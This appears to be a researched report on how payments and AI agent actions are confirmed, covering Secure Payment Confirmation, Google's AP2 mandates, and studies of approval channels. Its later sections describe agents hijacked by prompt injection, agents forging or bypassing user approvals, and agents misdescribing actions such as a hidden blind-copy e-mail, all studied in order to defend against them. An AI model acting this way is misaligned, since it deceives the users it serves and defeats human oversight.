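Secure Payment Confirmation covers most of what European law requires for dynamic linking. The browser shows the payer the amount and the payee, and the signature is valid only for that amount and payee. The scheme does less to meet the rule that nobody may alter the displayed information, because on an infected laptop that protection depends on the browser. W3C (2023) presented the scheme as a way to help meet the European requirements, without claiming that it satisfies them by itself.

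On 15 June 2023, W3C made Secure Payment Confirmation a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which it invites companies to implement a specification. The specification was still at that stage in the draft of 2 July 2026. To advance, it needs two independent implementations that work together. *Dynamic Linking with Passkeys* (Delitz, 2024), a vendor's guide last updated in May 2026, lists only Chrome and Edge as supporting it, and both use the same underlying code.

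Google continues to develop it. In February, a Google developer told Jacobs (2026) of W3C that browser-bound keys were available to all Chrome users on macOS and Windows and that a new window design was arriving. The scheme is also used outside card payments. Dfns describes in *WebAuthn Updates* how its customers use it to approve cryptocurrency transfers and smart contract calls. But banks still need another method for customers on Safari or Firefox.

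### Authenticators with their own screens

An authenticator with a screen could show the rent order even if malware controlled the browser. Wultra makes a FIDO2 authenticator of this kind, Talisman, for banks. Getting the order to the device is difficult because WebAuthn has no field for it.

One workaround uses the credential ID, a label that tells the authenticator which key to use. The browser passes it on without hashing it, so a bank could presumably add the payment details to it. In a 2025 comment, Bradley advised Dvořák against what seems to be this approach. The approach fails with passkeys that the device finds without a label from the site, long labels triggered bugs in Apple's systems, and it probably breaks FIDO's certification rules. Chrome and other browsers had already blocked similar workarounds. Lindemann's October 2025 request for an official channel, in place of fields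 meant for other purposes, seems to refer to the same practice.

The device has to sign the text of the order as well as display it, and the bank has to check that text, as with Android Protected Confirmation. A standard passkey signature does not cover the credential ID, so malware could put a label for 250 euros there and send it with the hash of an order for 2,500 euros.

Secure Payment Confirmation doesn't provide this channel either. Its specification tells the browser to use passkeys on the device itself, which leaves out separate security keys. At the W3C payments meeting in March 2026, Bradley said banks were worried about hijacked browsers when a customer signs with a phone for a payment on a laptop. The laptop's browser still collects all the client data, so the phone has no payment details to show. Thinking aloud, he described a possible design in which the phone or another authenticator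 would show the transaction and build the signed record. The meeting did not adopt it.

### Digital credential wallets

The other route uses digital credentials instead of WebAuthn. A digital credential is a signed statement about a person, such as an identity card or proof of a bank account, which the person keeps in a wallet app on a phone. A website can request one through the browser, using a protocol called OpenID for Verifiable Presentations. The site can attach the details of a transaction to the request, and the wallet shows them to the user and includes a hash of them in what it signs.

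The wallet receives the transaction itself, so it can display it. If the user banks on a laptop and keeps the wallet on a phone, malware in the laptop's browser can change the order to 2,500 euros, but the phone will show the changed amount, much as a card reader would. If the user banks on the same phone that holds the wallet, the wallet has the same weakness as a bank's approval app on that phone.

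Bradley cited this work as a reason not to retrofit WebAuthn. In March 2025 he wrote that a European pilot project was already testing transaction signing with such wallets, and that he was working on payments of this kind with Germany's innovation agency. He feared that a second method in WebAuthn would add to the confusion. For a bank choosing now, the practical difference is that customers already have passkeys on their phones and laptops, while a credential wallet requires an app, an issuer and a credential that many customers do not yet have.

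## Mandates that authorize purchases by AI agents

If a user asks an AI agent to buy running shoes for under 120 euros by Friday, the price might fall below that at three in the morning, when the user is asleep and can't approve the purchase. With a mandate, the user approves in advance by signing a statement of what the agent may buy and within what limits. Shops and payment companies check the purchase against this statement.

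Google announced a protocol for such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. According to the PYMNTS trade news report *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, Google said more than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal.

### From three mandates to two

In the first version of AP2, a user who was present to approve the purchase signed a Cart Mandate, which listed the exact goods and price. A user who would not be present signed an Intent Mandate, which described in ordinary language what the agent understood the user to want, such as two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible for no more than 1,000 dollars. A separate Payment Mandate indicated to the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

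The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two mandates, a Checkout Mandate that covers the goods and a Payment Mandate that covers the money. Each can be open, meaning it sets limits, or closed, meaning it applies to one particular order. The old names still appear in places, such as "Cart Mandate" in one of AP2's guides.

| Mandate | Who signs it when the user is absent | What it fixes | Who checks it |
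| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Checkout Mandate | The user, or the agent's maker after the user consents | Acceptable products, quantities and shops | The shop |
| Open Payment Mandate | The same | Limits on amount, payee, card and date | The credential provider, card network and payment processor |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The agent | One order that the shop has signed | The shop |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The agent | One payee, amount and card for that order | The credential provider, card network and payment processor |

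The credential provider is the company that holds the user's card details, such as a digital wallet. Under these rules, the bank that issued the card has no checks to perform unless it is also the credential provider. If the user is present, they sign the closed mandates directly, and no open mandates are needed.

Version 0.2 also replaced the Intent Mandate's description with limits that software can check. A shop's server can verify that a price is below 120 euros, but not that a seat is close to the stage. Under the old version, the shop had to interpret such a description and could ask the user to return if it was unsure.

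### Shoes under 120 euros by Friday

Before the user leaves, the agent searches and finds two suitable models in the right size at two shops. It then drafts both open mandates. Using the fields in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the open Payment Mandate would look roughly like this:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 11999 },
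    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": ["(shop A)", "(shop B)"] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "(hash of the open Checkout Mandate)" }
  ],
  "cnf": "(the agent's public key)",
  "exp": "(Friday, midnight)"
}
```

The amount is in cents, so 11999 means 119.99 euros. AP2's example of this limit gives a maximum of 100.50, although AP2 defines the field as a whole number of cents. A developer who followed the example and wrote 120, meaning 120 euros, would limit the user to 1.20 euros.

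AP2's open *Checkout Mandate* lists the identifiers of the products the agent may buy, and the shop compares the order with that list. A request for "running shoes" therefore has to become a list of particular products before the user signs. If another shop later has a better offer, the agent can't use it without asking the user again.

Suppose that on Wednesday night shop A cuts the price of one model to 114.90 euros and charges 4.95 for delivery.

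1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs an order for 119.85 euros.
2. The agent computes a hash of the signed order, puts it in both closed mandates and signs them with its own key. It also includes a hash of each open mandate, so nobody can pair the closed one with different limits.
3. The credential provider checks the signature on the open Payment Mandate, then the agent's signature on the closed one. It confirms that the amount is within the limit and that shop A is on the list, and issues a payment token for this order.
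4. The shop checks that the hash matches the order it signed and that the order contains one pair of the listed shoes.
5. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If delivery had cost 5.95, the total would have been 120.85 and the credential provider would have had to refuse. If a shop or provider can't tell whether an order fits the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact order.

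The price limit is in the mandate that goes to the payment companies, so Shop A doesn't learn the user's maximum unless it processes its own payments. This is an improvement on the Intent Mandate, which revealed the budget to the seller. A shop that knew the user would pay 119.99 would have less reason to cut its price.

### What a hostile agent could still do

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, in which instructions in text that an agent reads take over the agent. It therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker and relies on the limits to contain the damage. In the shoe example, a hijacked agent can't pay a stranger, spend 500 euros on one order or buy a television, but it can choose the more expensive pair of shoes.

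The agent may also be able to buy twice. Under AP2, the agent is not supposed to sign a second order under the same open mandate until it has a signed rejection of the first, but AP2 assumes the agent may be hostile, and a hostile agent could ignore this rule. The credential provider, network and processor may reject overlapping orders, but AP2 does not require them to. With two shops on the list, the agent could place an order with each and spend up to 239.98 euros.

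As one remedy, AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that the agent's maker put the signing key behind ordinary code that checks each closed mandate before signing it, but a shop can't easily tell whether the maker has done this. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, sets a stricter requirement that verifiers reject a reused mandate unless its recurrence and budget limits permit the reuse.

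### The trusted surface

The user signs the open mandates on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, which must show the mandate's content, obtain the user's consent and create the signed mandate. AP2 does not allow a language model to run the surface. The surface can be a wallet or bank app, a browser, the phone's operating system, or a part of the shopping agent's own app that runs on ordinary code.

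The last option protects the prompt from a hijacked language model but not from malware that controls the app. Such malware could falsify the prompt, as it can in a bank's single app. AP2 does not require a reserved screen area, a physical button or device attestation, so a trusted surface need not be a trusted display.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to produce the signature. In the first, an issuer such as a bank gives the user a digital credential, and the wallet that holds it signs the mandate. In the second, the agent's maker signs with its own key after its trusted surface obtains the user's consent. The maker has to keep that key out of the agent's reach. With the second method, a shop has only the maker's assurance that the user agreed, even if the user later disputes what the maker's agent bought.

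The example wallet request in the same document has a different weakness. The agent sends the wallet two items, one with the shop's name, the amount and a table of goods for the confirmation screen, and another with the mandates to sign. A wallet that displayed the first item without comparing it with the second could show 15 dollars and sign for 150. The example is only an illustration, and AP2 elsewhere expects the surface to display the mandate itself, but a developer who copied the example would have to add the comparison.

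### An audit of the reference code

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested approval systems for AI agents against twelve kinds of attack, five of which applied to AP2. They ran the limit checks in version 0.2.0 of AP2's reference code and read the source of its sample confirmation card.

| Attack | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Send two amounts that cancel out, such as 10,000 and −10,000 | Failed, because AP2 has a single whole-number amount |
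| Use a misleading payee name to redirect the payment | Failed, because AP2 compares identifiers |
| Change a payee or currency that the user had fixed | Failed |
| Make two different payees look the same on the card | Possible with the sample card |
| Split a large payment into several small ones | Possible unless the company using the code keeps count |

The sample card shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, while the signature is tied to the payee's identifier. A thief could register a shop under the same name as shop A, and a hijacked agent could put the thief's identifier in the mandate. The user would read a familiar name and sign, and every later check would pass. The card also doesn't limit the name's length or handle invisible characters. Goods seem to have the same problem, since the user reads a product's title but the shop checks its identifier. A surface could avoid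 this by looking up the name for each identifier in a source it trusts. It could at least show the shop's web address, for which AP2 has an optional field.

The splitting attack applies to mandates for repeated purchases. A user can set a total budget, and AP2 requires whoever checks a payment to add up the earlier ones. The reference code leaves the caller to store and supply that running total. If the caller doesn't, two payments of 60 euros would both pass under a budget of 100 euros. The total is harder to track when a mandate lists cards from two providers, since each provider might not see the other's payments.

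Kodathala and colleagues attribute both weaknesses to the sample or to the companies that build on it, and say the signed mandates withstood the tests. They have a rival design, but they published their code, so others can repeat the tests. The distinction between protocol and sample may matter less in practice, because AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* encourages developers to build their own versions from the samples.

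### Other reviews and other schemes

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reviewed the earlier version of the protocol in *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*. The review warned of forged mandates and of attackers who coerce the agent. It recommended keeping keys in protected hardware and limiting how long an Intent Mandate lasts. The sample open mandates in version 0.2 expire after an hour. AP2 recommends the shortest workable period, which is several days for the shoe purchase.

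*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) uses mathematical models to compare the security properties of AP2 with those of three other protocols, including x402, which is for cryptocurrency payments, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe.

*Protocol Deep Dive*, an unsigned online report and so a weak source, says that OpenAI and Stripe's scheme connects a chatbot directly to the shop's checkout and Stripe's payment system. It also says that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, focuses on authenticating agents to servers. With that protocol, a shop would know whose agent it is dealing with but not what the customer agreed to buy, so it could plausibly want a mandate as well.

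According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on the specification will continue in two groups of the FIDO Alliance, which also develops the standards behind passkeys. A FIDO standard could settle some questions that version 0.2 leaves open, including how parties use mandates in a dispute.

There is little evidence that AP2 mandates are used for real purchases, and Google does not appear to have published figures for them. AP2's samples simulate payment companies and move no money. According to its FAQ, AP2 will become critical when users delegate purchases to agents "in the near future". Google's existing feature that buys from a shop's website at the user's direction is separate from AP2. *AP2 Mandates*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for online shopping, makes mandates an optional extension that works only if both the shop and the shopping platform support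 it.

### Approving purchases that nobody has seen

The main argument for consent in advance is that it replaces many prompts with one. An agent that buys groceries every week would otherwise ask for approval each time, which can lead the user to approve out of habit. A payment company's software checks the amount and the payee against the limits the same way on every purchase. The user is also more likely to read carefully when setting up a task than when a prompt interrupts dinner.

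The objection is that the user has approved a set of purchases without seeing any of them. In the shoe example the set is small, with two models, two shops and a maximum price, and the user would probably accept any purchase in it. But AP2 makes limits optional, so a user looking for the lowest price anywhere could leave the shops and products unrestricted. A thief's shop could then sell the agent worthless shoes for 119.99 euros, and the payment would pass the checks. The list of payees is the limit that does most to prevent theft, but a bargain hunter has the most reason to drop it. Dynamic linking might rule out such a mandate in Europe.

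Lengthening the list doesn't entirely solve this. The agent drafts the mandate, so a hijacked agent can add a shop the attacker chose. The user can easily notice the addition in a list of two shops but is unlikely to in a list of thirty. Nobody appears to have tested how well people read such lists, so the strongest argument for mandates, that people will read one prompt carefully, is still an assumption.

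A mandate also helps the shop more than the user in some disputes. The first version of AP2 described cases where the user approved the wrong item and where the agent broke the user's instructions. It didn't cover an agent that stays within the user's limits but makes a bad choice. In that case, the signatures would show a valid purchase, and each payment network would decide who bears the loss.

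AP2 advises companies to let users see their active mandates, to keep mandates short-lived and to notify users even when the agent acts alone. A notification after a purchase is useful if the shop accepts returns, but much less useful if the agent made an irreversible cryptocurrency payment.

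## What a confirmation channel for AI agent actions needs

An AI agent that pays its user's bills can be in the same position as the malware in the rent example. Users give agents access to their e-mail, browser, payment methods and terminal, and the agent's request for approval often appears in one of those places. The agent may then be able to alter the request or answer it. Even an agent that isn't malicious might do this if it has misunderstood the task or if an attacker has taken it over through an instruction hidden in an invoice.

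*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, October 2026) works out what a confirmation channel needs to guarantee an "inalienable human-in-the-loop". This means that a person must approve an AI system's action before it happens, and the agent can't supply that approval in the person's place. According to the paper, agents have already passed approval steps that ran through resources they could reach.

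### Approval prompts in current products

Claude Code, a coding agent, by default asked the user before running a command or modifying a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic changed that default on several plans in August 2026. LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, let a developer pause the agent before a chosen action until someone approves it. In all three, as Breckenridge and colleagues point out, the person's answer is a signal from code on the machine where the agent runs. The makers limit what the agent can access on that machine, often successfully, but the approval is only as secure as those limits.

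Browser agents, such as Claude in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, have a similar weakness. A website can add its own confirmation step, but the agent may also have access to the place where the request arrives. Some banks have begun to block agents or limit them to read-only access because they cannot tell an authorized agent from a rogue one.

Kodathala and colleagues tested nine agent runtimes, the programs that carry out an agent's actions, and read the code of a tenth. For eight approval mechanisms, they could test whether the action executed was the one the person had approved. Three allowed only the approved action to run. A fourth did too, unless someone could write to its stored sessions. In the other four, the action could change after approval. None of the runtimes seemed to produce a signed record that an outsider could check.

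These results apply to the defaults, and a careful developer could close some of the gaps. The team also wrote test procedures for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor but did not run them.

### Why the agent can impersonate the user

Breckenridge and colleagues start with three parties: the user, the platform that the agent controls, and the service that carries out the action, such as a bank. Every message between the user and the bank passes through the platform. They require two things of an approval protocol:

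- *Completeness*: if an honest user approves an action, the service accepts the approval.
- *Approval-binding*: the service never accepts an approval for an action unless the user saw that action and approved it.

They prove that no protocol among these three parties can have both properties. In the proof, the agent runs its own imitation of the user. Suppose the agent orders a payment of 2,500 euros to a stranger. From enrollment onwards, the agent gives the imitation every message the bank sends for the user. The imitation follows the protocol's instructions and approves the payment. The bank then receives the same messages that an honest, approving user would have sent. Completeness requires the bank to accept those messages, so it accepts the forged approval even though the real user has seen nothing. The result would hold even if people could do cryptography in their heads, because the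 imitation could do the same calculations.

The proof assumes that the user and the bank share no secret at the start. A password that the user types on the platform doesn't make the protocol secure, because the agent can read it. A list of one-time codes that the user collects from a bank branch falls outside the theorem, because Breckenridge and colleagues count a branch as a trusted party outside the agent's control.

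The theorem applies to an agent with full control of the platform and doesn't address how often agents gain it. Whether to plan for that depends on the stakes. A bank can't inspect its customers' laptops, so it has good reason to assume that an agent fully controls them. A programmer whose agent edits files in a single folder, with backups, may reasonably rely on software limits.

### The condition on each side

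A trusted device outside the agent's control makes a protocol possible, but only if the device has a protected link to the user and another to the service. Each link needs protection in only one direction.

| Link | From the device | To the device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the user | It can show the user something the agent can't read | It can receive something from the user that the agent can't forge |
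| With the service | It can send the service something the agent can't forge | It can receive something from the service that the agent can't read |

The condition is exact: one protected direction in each row is enough, and without one in each row no protocol works.

A device with a private screen can use the first option in the user's row. It shows the order for 2,500 euros with a fresh code, and the user types the code into the laptop only if the order is right. The device signs the order once it gets the code back. The agent can't supply the code itself because it has no access to the device's screen. With the second option, the user enters the payee and the amount on the device's keypad, as Barclays customers did with their card readers.

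A button conveys only yes or no, so it meets the condition only with a trusted display.

The service's row matters mainly at enrollment, when the bank learns which public key belongs to the user's device. The device can send its key with an attestation, or the bank can send the device a secret that the agent can't read, which the device then uses to authenticate its new key. Without either, the agent can enroll an imitation of the device, and the bank will accept the imitation's signatures from then on. If the link on the user's side is missing, the agent can imitate the user to the device.

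An agent that can't forge approvals can still block or delay them. If the user approves cancelling one hotel booking and making another, but the agent forwards only the second approval, the user pays for two rooms. Breckenridge and colleagues leave such problems to the service, along with the choice of which actions need approval.

They also rely on the service to refuse unapproved actions. A bank can do that, but no comparable service controls an agent's access to the files on its user's laptop. Protecting those files would require a separate program, isolated from the agent, to control access.

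### Keys that the user can't hand over

If the user is honest, an attested key is enough. But some users may want to avoid confirming actions themselves, either to save effort or to blame the agent later for something they wanted done. If the device lets them copy the key out, they can give it to the agent, and the service can't distinguish the agent's confirmations from the user's.

Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol weak if it is secure only when the user is honest, and strong if it is secure even when the user tries to delegate approvals. A strong protocol requires attestation that nobody can extract the key. This level of security could matter under laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of some AI systems without specifying how to prove it. Even then, the signature proves only that a person approved the action, not that they paid attention. The security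 model also does not cover users who rig up a machine to press the button or hand the device to someone else.

Their classification of existing devices is stricter than most product descriptions.

| Device or method | What it lacks | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wultra Talisman, a bank token with a screen | Nothing | Strong |
| Ledger Nano X, Flex or Stax, with an app written for the purpose | Nothing | Strong |
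| Ledger Nano X, with a key derived from the recovery words | A key that the user can't copy | Weak |
| Countersign, their own phone app | Nothing, if the phone's operating system is intact | Strong |
| Security key without a screen | A trusted display | Neither |
| Duo's push approval app | Attestation that the service can check | Neither |
| World app, for proving that a user is human | Trusted input | Neither |
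| Code from an authenticator app, text message or e-mail | All of the above | Neither |

A security key holds an attested cryptographic key that nobody can copy, and it has a button that software can't press. It fails as a confirmation channel for agent actions because the user has to trust the agent's platform to describe what the device is signing.

Duo's app shows the request on a separate phone, and a company can require a fingerprint. The app still fails because the company receives only Duo's report that the user allowed the request, with no evidence of where the key is. The app is closed-source, so Breckenridge and colleagues assumed in its favour that its signature covers the text on the screen. They accept that the app could reach the strong level on Android for a company that trusts Duo to check everything on its behalf.

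A code from an app or an e-mail is a poor way to confirm an agent's action, because it doesn't identify the action and the user types it into the platform that the agent controls. If the agent can read the inbox, it can enter an e-mailed code without the user. Companies can warn users to keep agents out of that inbox, but this makes users responsible for a separation that the service could enforce. Number matching has a similar weakness, because the agent may control the screen that shows the number.

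The Talisman's classification needs checking. Breckenridge and colleagues write that the service puts the action in the WebAuthn challenge and that the token displays it, but an authenticator can't read the challenge that a browser passes on, as Wultra's own engineer found. The token belongs in the table only if it receives the action by another route and its signature covers what it displays.

The table's Ledger rows describe what the hardware could do, since no current Ledger app does it. The table therefore includes no device that a person could buy today and use to approve any kind of agent action.

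### A prototype on ordinary phones

Countersign is meant to fill that gap without new hardware. It works like this:

1. At enrollment, the app creates a signing key in the phone's protected hardware and sends the public key to the service with an attestation from Google or Apple.
2. When an agent requests an action, the app receives the text of the action. This connection needs no protection, because the signature will cover whatever text the app displays.
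3. The user reads the text and approves it with a fingerprint or face.
4. The hardware signs exactly the text that the app displayed, and the service checks the signature before it acts.

The core of the server is about 800 lines of code, and each phone app is about 150. If an agent on a laptop changes a rent payment into a 2,500-euro transfer to a stranger, the phone shows the changed order, much as a card reader would.

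Countersign has the same weak point as today's banking apps. The phone's operating system controls the screen, and the protected hardware can't detect what the user was reading. Countersign therefore depends on the service checking that the operating system is unmodified.

On Android, the app requests a fresh check for every approval. But Android measures its system software only when the phone starts, so malware that took over the kernel afterwards would go unnoticed until the next restart. On iPhones, the service can't tell whether someone has removed Apple's restrictions, and it can't repeat the check after enrollment. The iPhone's hardware also doesn't attest that each signature needs a fingerprint or face, so the service has to rely on the app for that.

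Breckenridge and colleagues say that Android Protected Confirmation would have removed the reliance on Android, but few phones support it.

Countersign separates the channels only if the agent runs on another machine. Some agents operate the phone itself, using the permissions that Android grants to accessibility tools. Such an agent could read Countersign's prompt but not supply the fingerprint, and Countersign blocks other apps from drawing over the prompt. An agent that gained control of the operating system could falsify the prompt's text, as researchers did with the German banking apps.

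### Showing the action itself

Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the user sees an accurate statement of the action, but in many products the agent writes that statement. Kodathala and colleagues built ASU (Agent Step-Up), which generates the statement from the action itself. All of the agent's actions pass through a gateway, a server that the agent can't control and that holds the passwords and keys needed to carry them out.

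1. The agent sends the gateway an action, such as an e-mail to send, and can add an explanation.
2. The gateway turns the action into a canonical description, which has one fixed form for each possible action. It lists the tool, every argument and every recipient. The agent's explanation is not part of it.
3. A policy decides whether to allow the action, refuse it or ask the user.
4. If the policy says to ask, the user opens a page on their phone, which shows a card that the gateway has generated from the description.
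5. The user approves with a passkey, which signs a challenge computed from the description.
6. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and executes the description that it stored at step 2.

The challenge is roughly:

```
digest    = SHA-256(canonical description)
challenge = SHA-256(digest, approval identifier, random number)
```

The digest ties the signature to one exact action. The approval expires, and the identifier and random number make it valid only once. The gateway executes its stored copy, so nothing the agent sends after the approval can change the action. If the agent returns with different arguments, the gateway refuses.

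Suppose the user asks the agent to e-mail a weekly report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outside address and tells the user it is sending the report to the boss. That summary is accurate but leaves out the second recipient. The confirmation card's title lists both addresses, and a note below it counts the recipients. The agent's explanation appears at the bottom in a box marked as untrusted.

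The card also has to guard against arguments that the agent has written to mislead. It puts values in quotation marks, replaces invisible characters with visible markers and lists the agent's field names separately from the gateway's labels. By contrast, the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's server write the text of an approval form. When the researchers tested its Python software, the text reached the user's program unchanged, including hidden characters. The protocol's specification already recommends a different method for sensitive requests.

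A passkey signs the challenge without displaying it, so ASU depends on the gateway's page and the phone's browser to show the right card. Kodathala and colleagues used a program that checks proofs about security protocols to verify the design, under three assumptions:

- The user decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner of the phone can enroll the first passkey.
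- The page shows the card that matches the challenge.

When they dropped any one of these, the program found an attack. They meet the second with a one-time enrollment token that reaches the user outside the agent's channels. This resembles the option in which the service sends the device a secret, and it works only if the agent can't read the token.

The gateway also has to be the agent's only route to the account. An agent that can still reach the mail account through a signed-in browser can act without approval through the gateway. Kodathala and colleagues exclude agents that bypass the gateway.

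#### When the action is a click

In a browser, an agent's action may be a click on a button whose label is set by the web page. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees et al., 2026) describes a confirmation card that takes its details from the form the click would submit, including hidden fields. In one example, a button labelled "Save draft" submits a transfer of 5,000 to a stranger. A prompt based on the label would mention only saving a draft, while the card shows the transfer, the recipient and the amount. The browser draws the card outside the web page and makes Deny the default. It checks the recipient and amount again as the request is sent, in case the page has changed them.

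The design is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Attacks succeeded in 78 per cent of trials without a prompt, in 72 per cent with a prompt based on the label, and in none with the card. The approver was a program that refused everything the card marked as high risk, so that last result shows that the marking worked on the researchers' own test pages, but little about how people would respond to the card. Some models had only a handful of trials. The paper also gives the number of scenarios as 24 in some places and ten in another, and wrongly lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as an open-weight model. The researchers assume that the user's computer is trustworthy, so their card doesn't protect against an agent that has taken over the browser.

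### Tests with simulated and automated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 combinations of a normal task and a malicious instruction from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. The approvers were simulated. One compared whatever it saw with the user's task, and another accepted the agent's text as true whenever it was on the screen.

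| What the approver saw | Attacks that succeeded, careful approver | Attacks that succeeded, trusting approver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| The card, with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| The card, without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

The careful approver compares the whole card with what the task should produce. No person does this reliably, so 3 per cent is a best case. The remaining attacks were actions that the policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page. The card did not help the trusting approver until the researchers removed the agent's explanation. Removing it may deprive the user of some useful context, but the experiment gives designers little reason to keep it.

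A shorter card also let more attacks through. With a third simulated approver, which noticed only some differences, 20 per cent of attacks succeeded when the card showed just the payee and amount, compared with 6 per cent for the full card. The payee and amount are enough detail for a bank transfer, but an e-mail needs more because the harm may come from an attachment or an extra recipient.

#### Language models as approvers

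Some products now let a language model approve actions in place of the user. The researchers gave 15 models from nine companies 23 malicious requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. The models refused 30 per cent of the malicious requests when judging from the agent's description and 98 per cent when judging from the card. In the blind-copy example, all 15 approved the request from the description and refused it from the card. Every model did better with the card, and even the weakest refused 90 per cent of the malicious requests.

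The models also refused 16 per cent of the harmless requests when they saw the card and none when they saw the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. The message bodies were dummy text such as "<report placeholder>", which the card displayed, and 88 of the 103 refusals cited it. Without those 88, the rate would be about 2 per cent. The flaw can't explain the gain on malicious requests, because the models' refusal rate on those would still be 92 per cent if every refusal that mentioned the dummy text were counted as a miss.

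The same team designed the card and wrote the test requests by hand, so the percentages may not apply to other attacks. The comparison between the two views is more reliable, since the same models judged the same requests. Several of the malicious requests were impossible to detect from the description, even for a more attentive person or a better model.

### Whether the second device helps

Kodathala and colleagues also tested a version of ASU that showed the same card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature. Its results matched the phone version's in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and approver, and in every AgentDojo test. The three differences came from an option on the phone version that lets users approve similar actions in advance. The researchers report that the second device "adds nothing measurable".

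This result is consistent with the theorem that a trusted device is necessary, because the experiments assumed that the computer's display was already trusted. The agent could choose its actions and words but could never touch the display, so a phone could not improve on the card shown on the computer. The experiments show that moving a prompt to another screen doesn't by itself make a simulated approver better at spotting a bad request.

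The disagreement is about what the agent can reach. A prompt on the same computer may be enough to protect the user if the operating system reliably keeps the agent away from it, as the Windows secure desktop does with ordinary programs. If the agent can get control of the operating system, the prompt is part of the platform in the theorem, and no card design can make it secure. An experiment that compromised the display would presumably show a large advantage for the phone.

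Unlike the version on the computer, the phone also gives the bank a signature that anyone with the public key can check. Kodathala and colleagues consider a second device justified when the agent's computer may be compromised, or when someone else will later need proof of the approval. A 250-euro payment to a landlord meets both conditions, since the bank needs the proof and can't vouch for the laptop. Nobody in this line of work has yet run a study with people to test whether they read more carefully on a separate device.

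### Floods and routine prompts

An agent can raise genuine prompts much faster than a thief with a stolen password. Kodathala and colleagues tested seven approval mechanisms and found that none limited the number of requests. In five runtimes, the agent could create 20 pending approvals in a single turn.

ASU allows one pending request per session, merges identical requests and locks the agent out after three refusals. In tests with a simulated approver that sometimes missed a difference, a flood of malicious requests always got at least one approval without these limits, and still did 45 to 60 per cent of the time with them.

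Those figures depend heavily on the error rate assumed for the simulated approver. An approver who misses a bad request one time in five will accept at least one of three such requests about 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³). Locking the agent out after a single refusal would cut that to 20 per cent, but then one misunderstood request would stop an honest agent. Unlike the victim of a push attack, a user who refuses an agent's request can stop the agent and look at what it was doing. A design could pause the agent after the first refusal and ask the user whether to continue.

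The other remedy is to ask less often. In a simulation where each prompt made the user more likely to approve the next one, attacks succeeded in 35 per cent of sessions when the system asked about everything, 62 per cent when it asked about nothing, and 31 per cent when it asked only about amounts and new payees. In the last case, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions the system no longer asked about. The ranking of these policies changes with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the simulation can't identify the best one.

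Approving similar actions in advance has mixed effects. In one attack, the agent tried to extend permission for routine status e-mails to a new recipient. Advance approval cut the attack's success rate from 20 per cent to zero against the approver who sometimes missed a difference. Against an approver who often agreed without reading, it raised the rate from 30 to 70 per cent, because one careless approval also covered later actions. The mandates in Google's payment protocol carry the same risk.

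#### What users do with agent prompts

Users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Microsoft recorded 89 to 91 per cent for UAC prompts among administrators. As with UAC, the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But a harmful request would arrive among dozens that the user had good reason to approve.

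Anthropic responded by letting Claude make most permission decisions. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced this feature as a research preview, with safeguards that check actions before they run. In August 2026 the company made it the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. The company was evaluating its own product, but the claim is plausible for routine commands because people pay little attention to prompts they almost always accept.

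The user of a coding agent mainly wants to prevent damage, and an automated reviewer that sees the actual command may do that better than a tired person. But if an agent's payment turns out to be wrong, the bank has to know whether the customer agreed to it, and a decision by software from the agent's maker is no evidence of that. The bank would still need the customer's signature from a device that the agent couldn't operate, at least for a new payee or a large amount.
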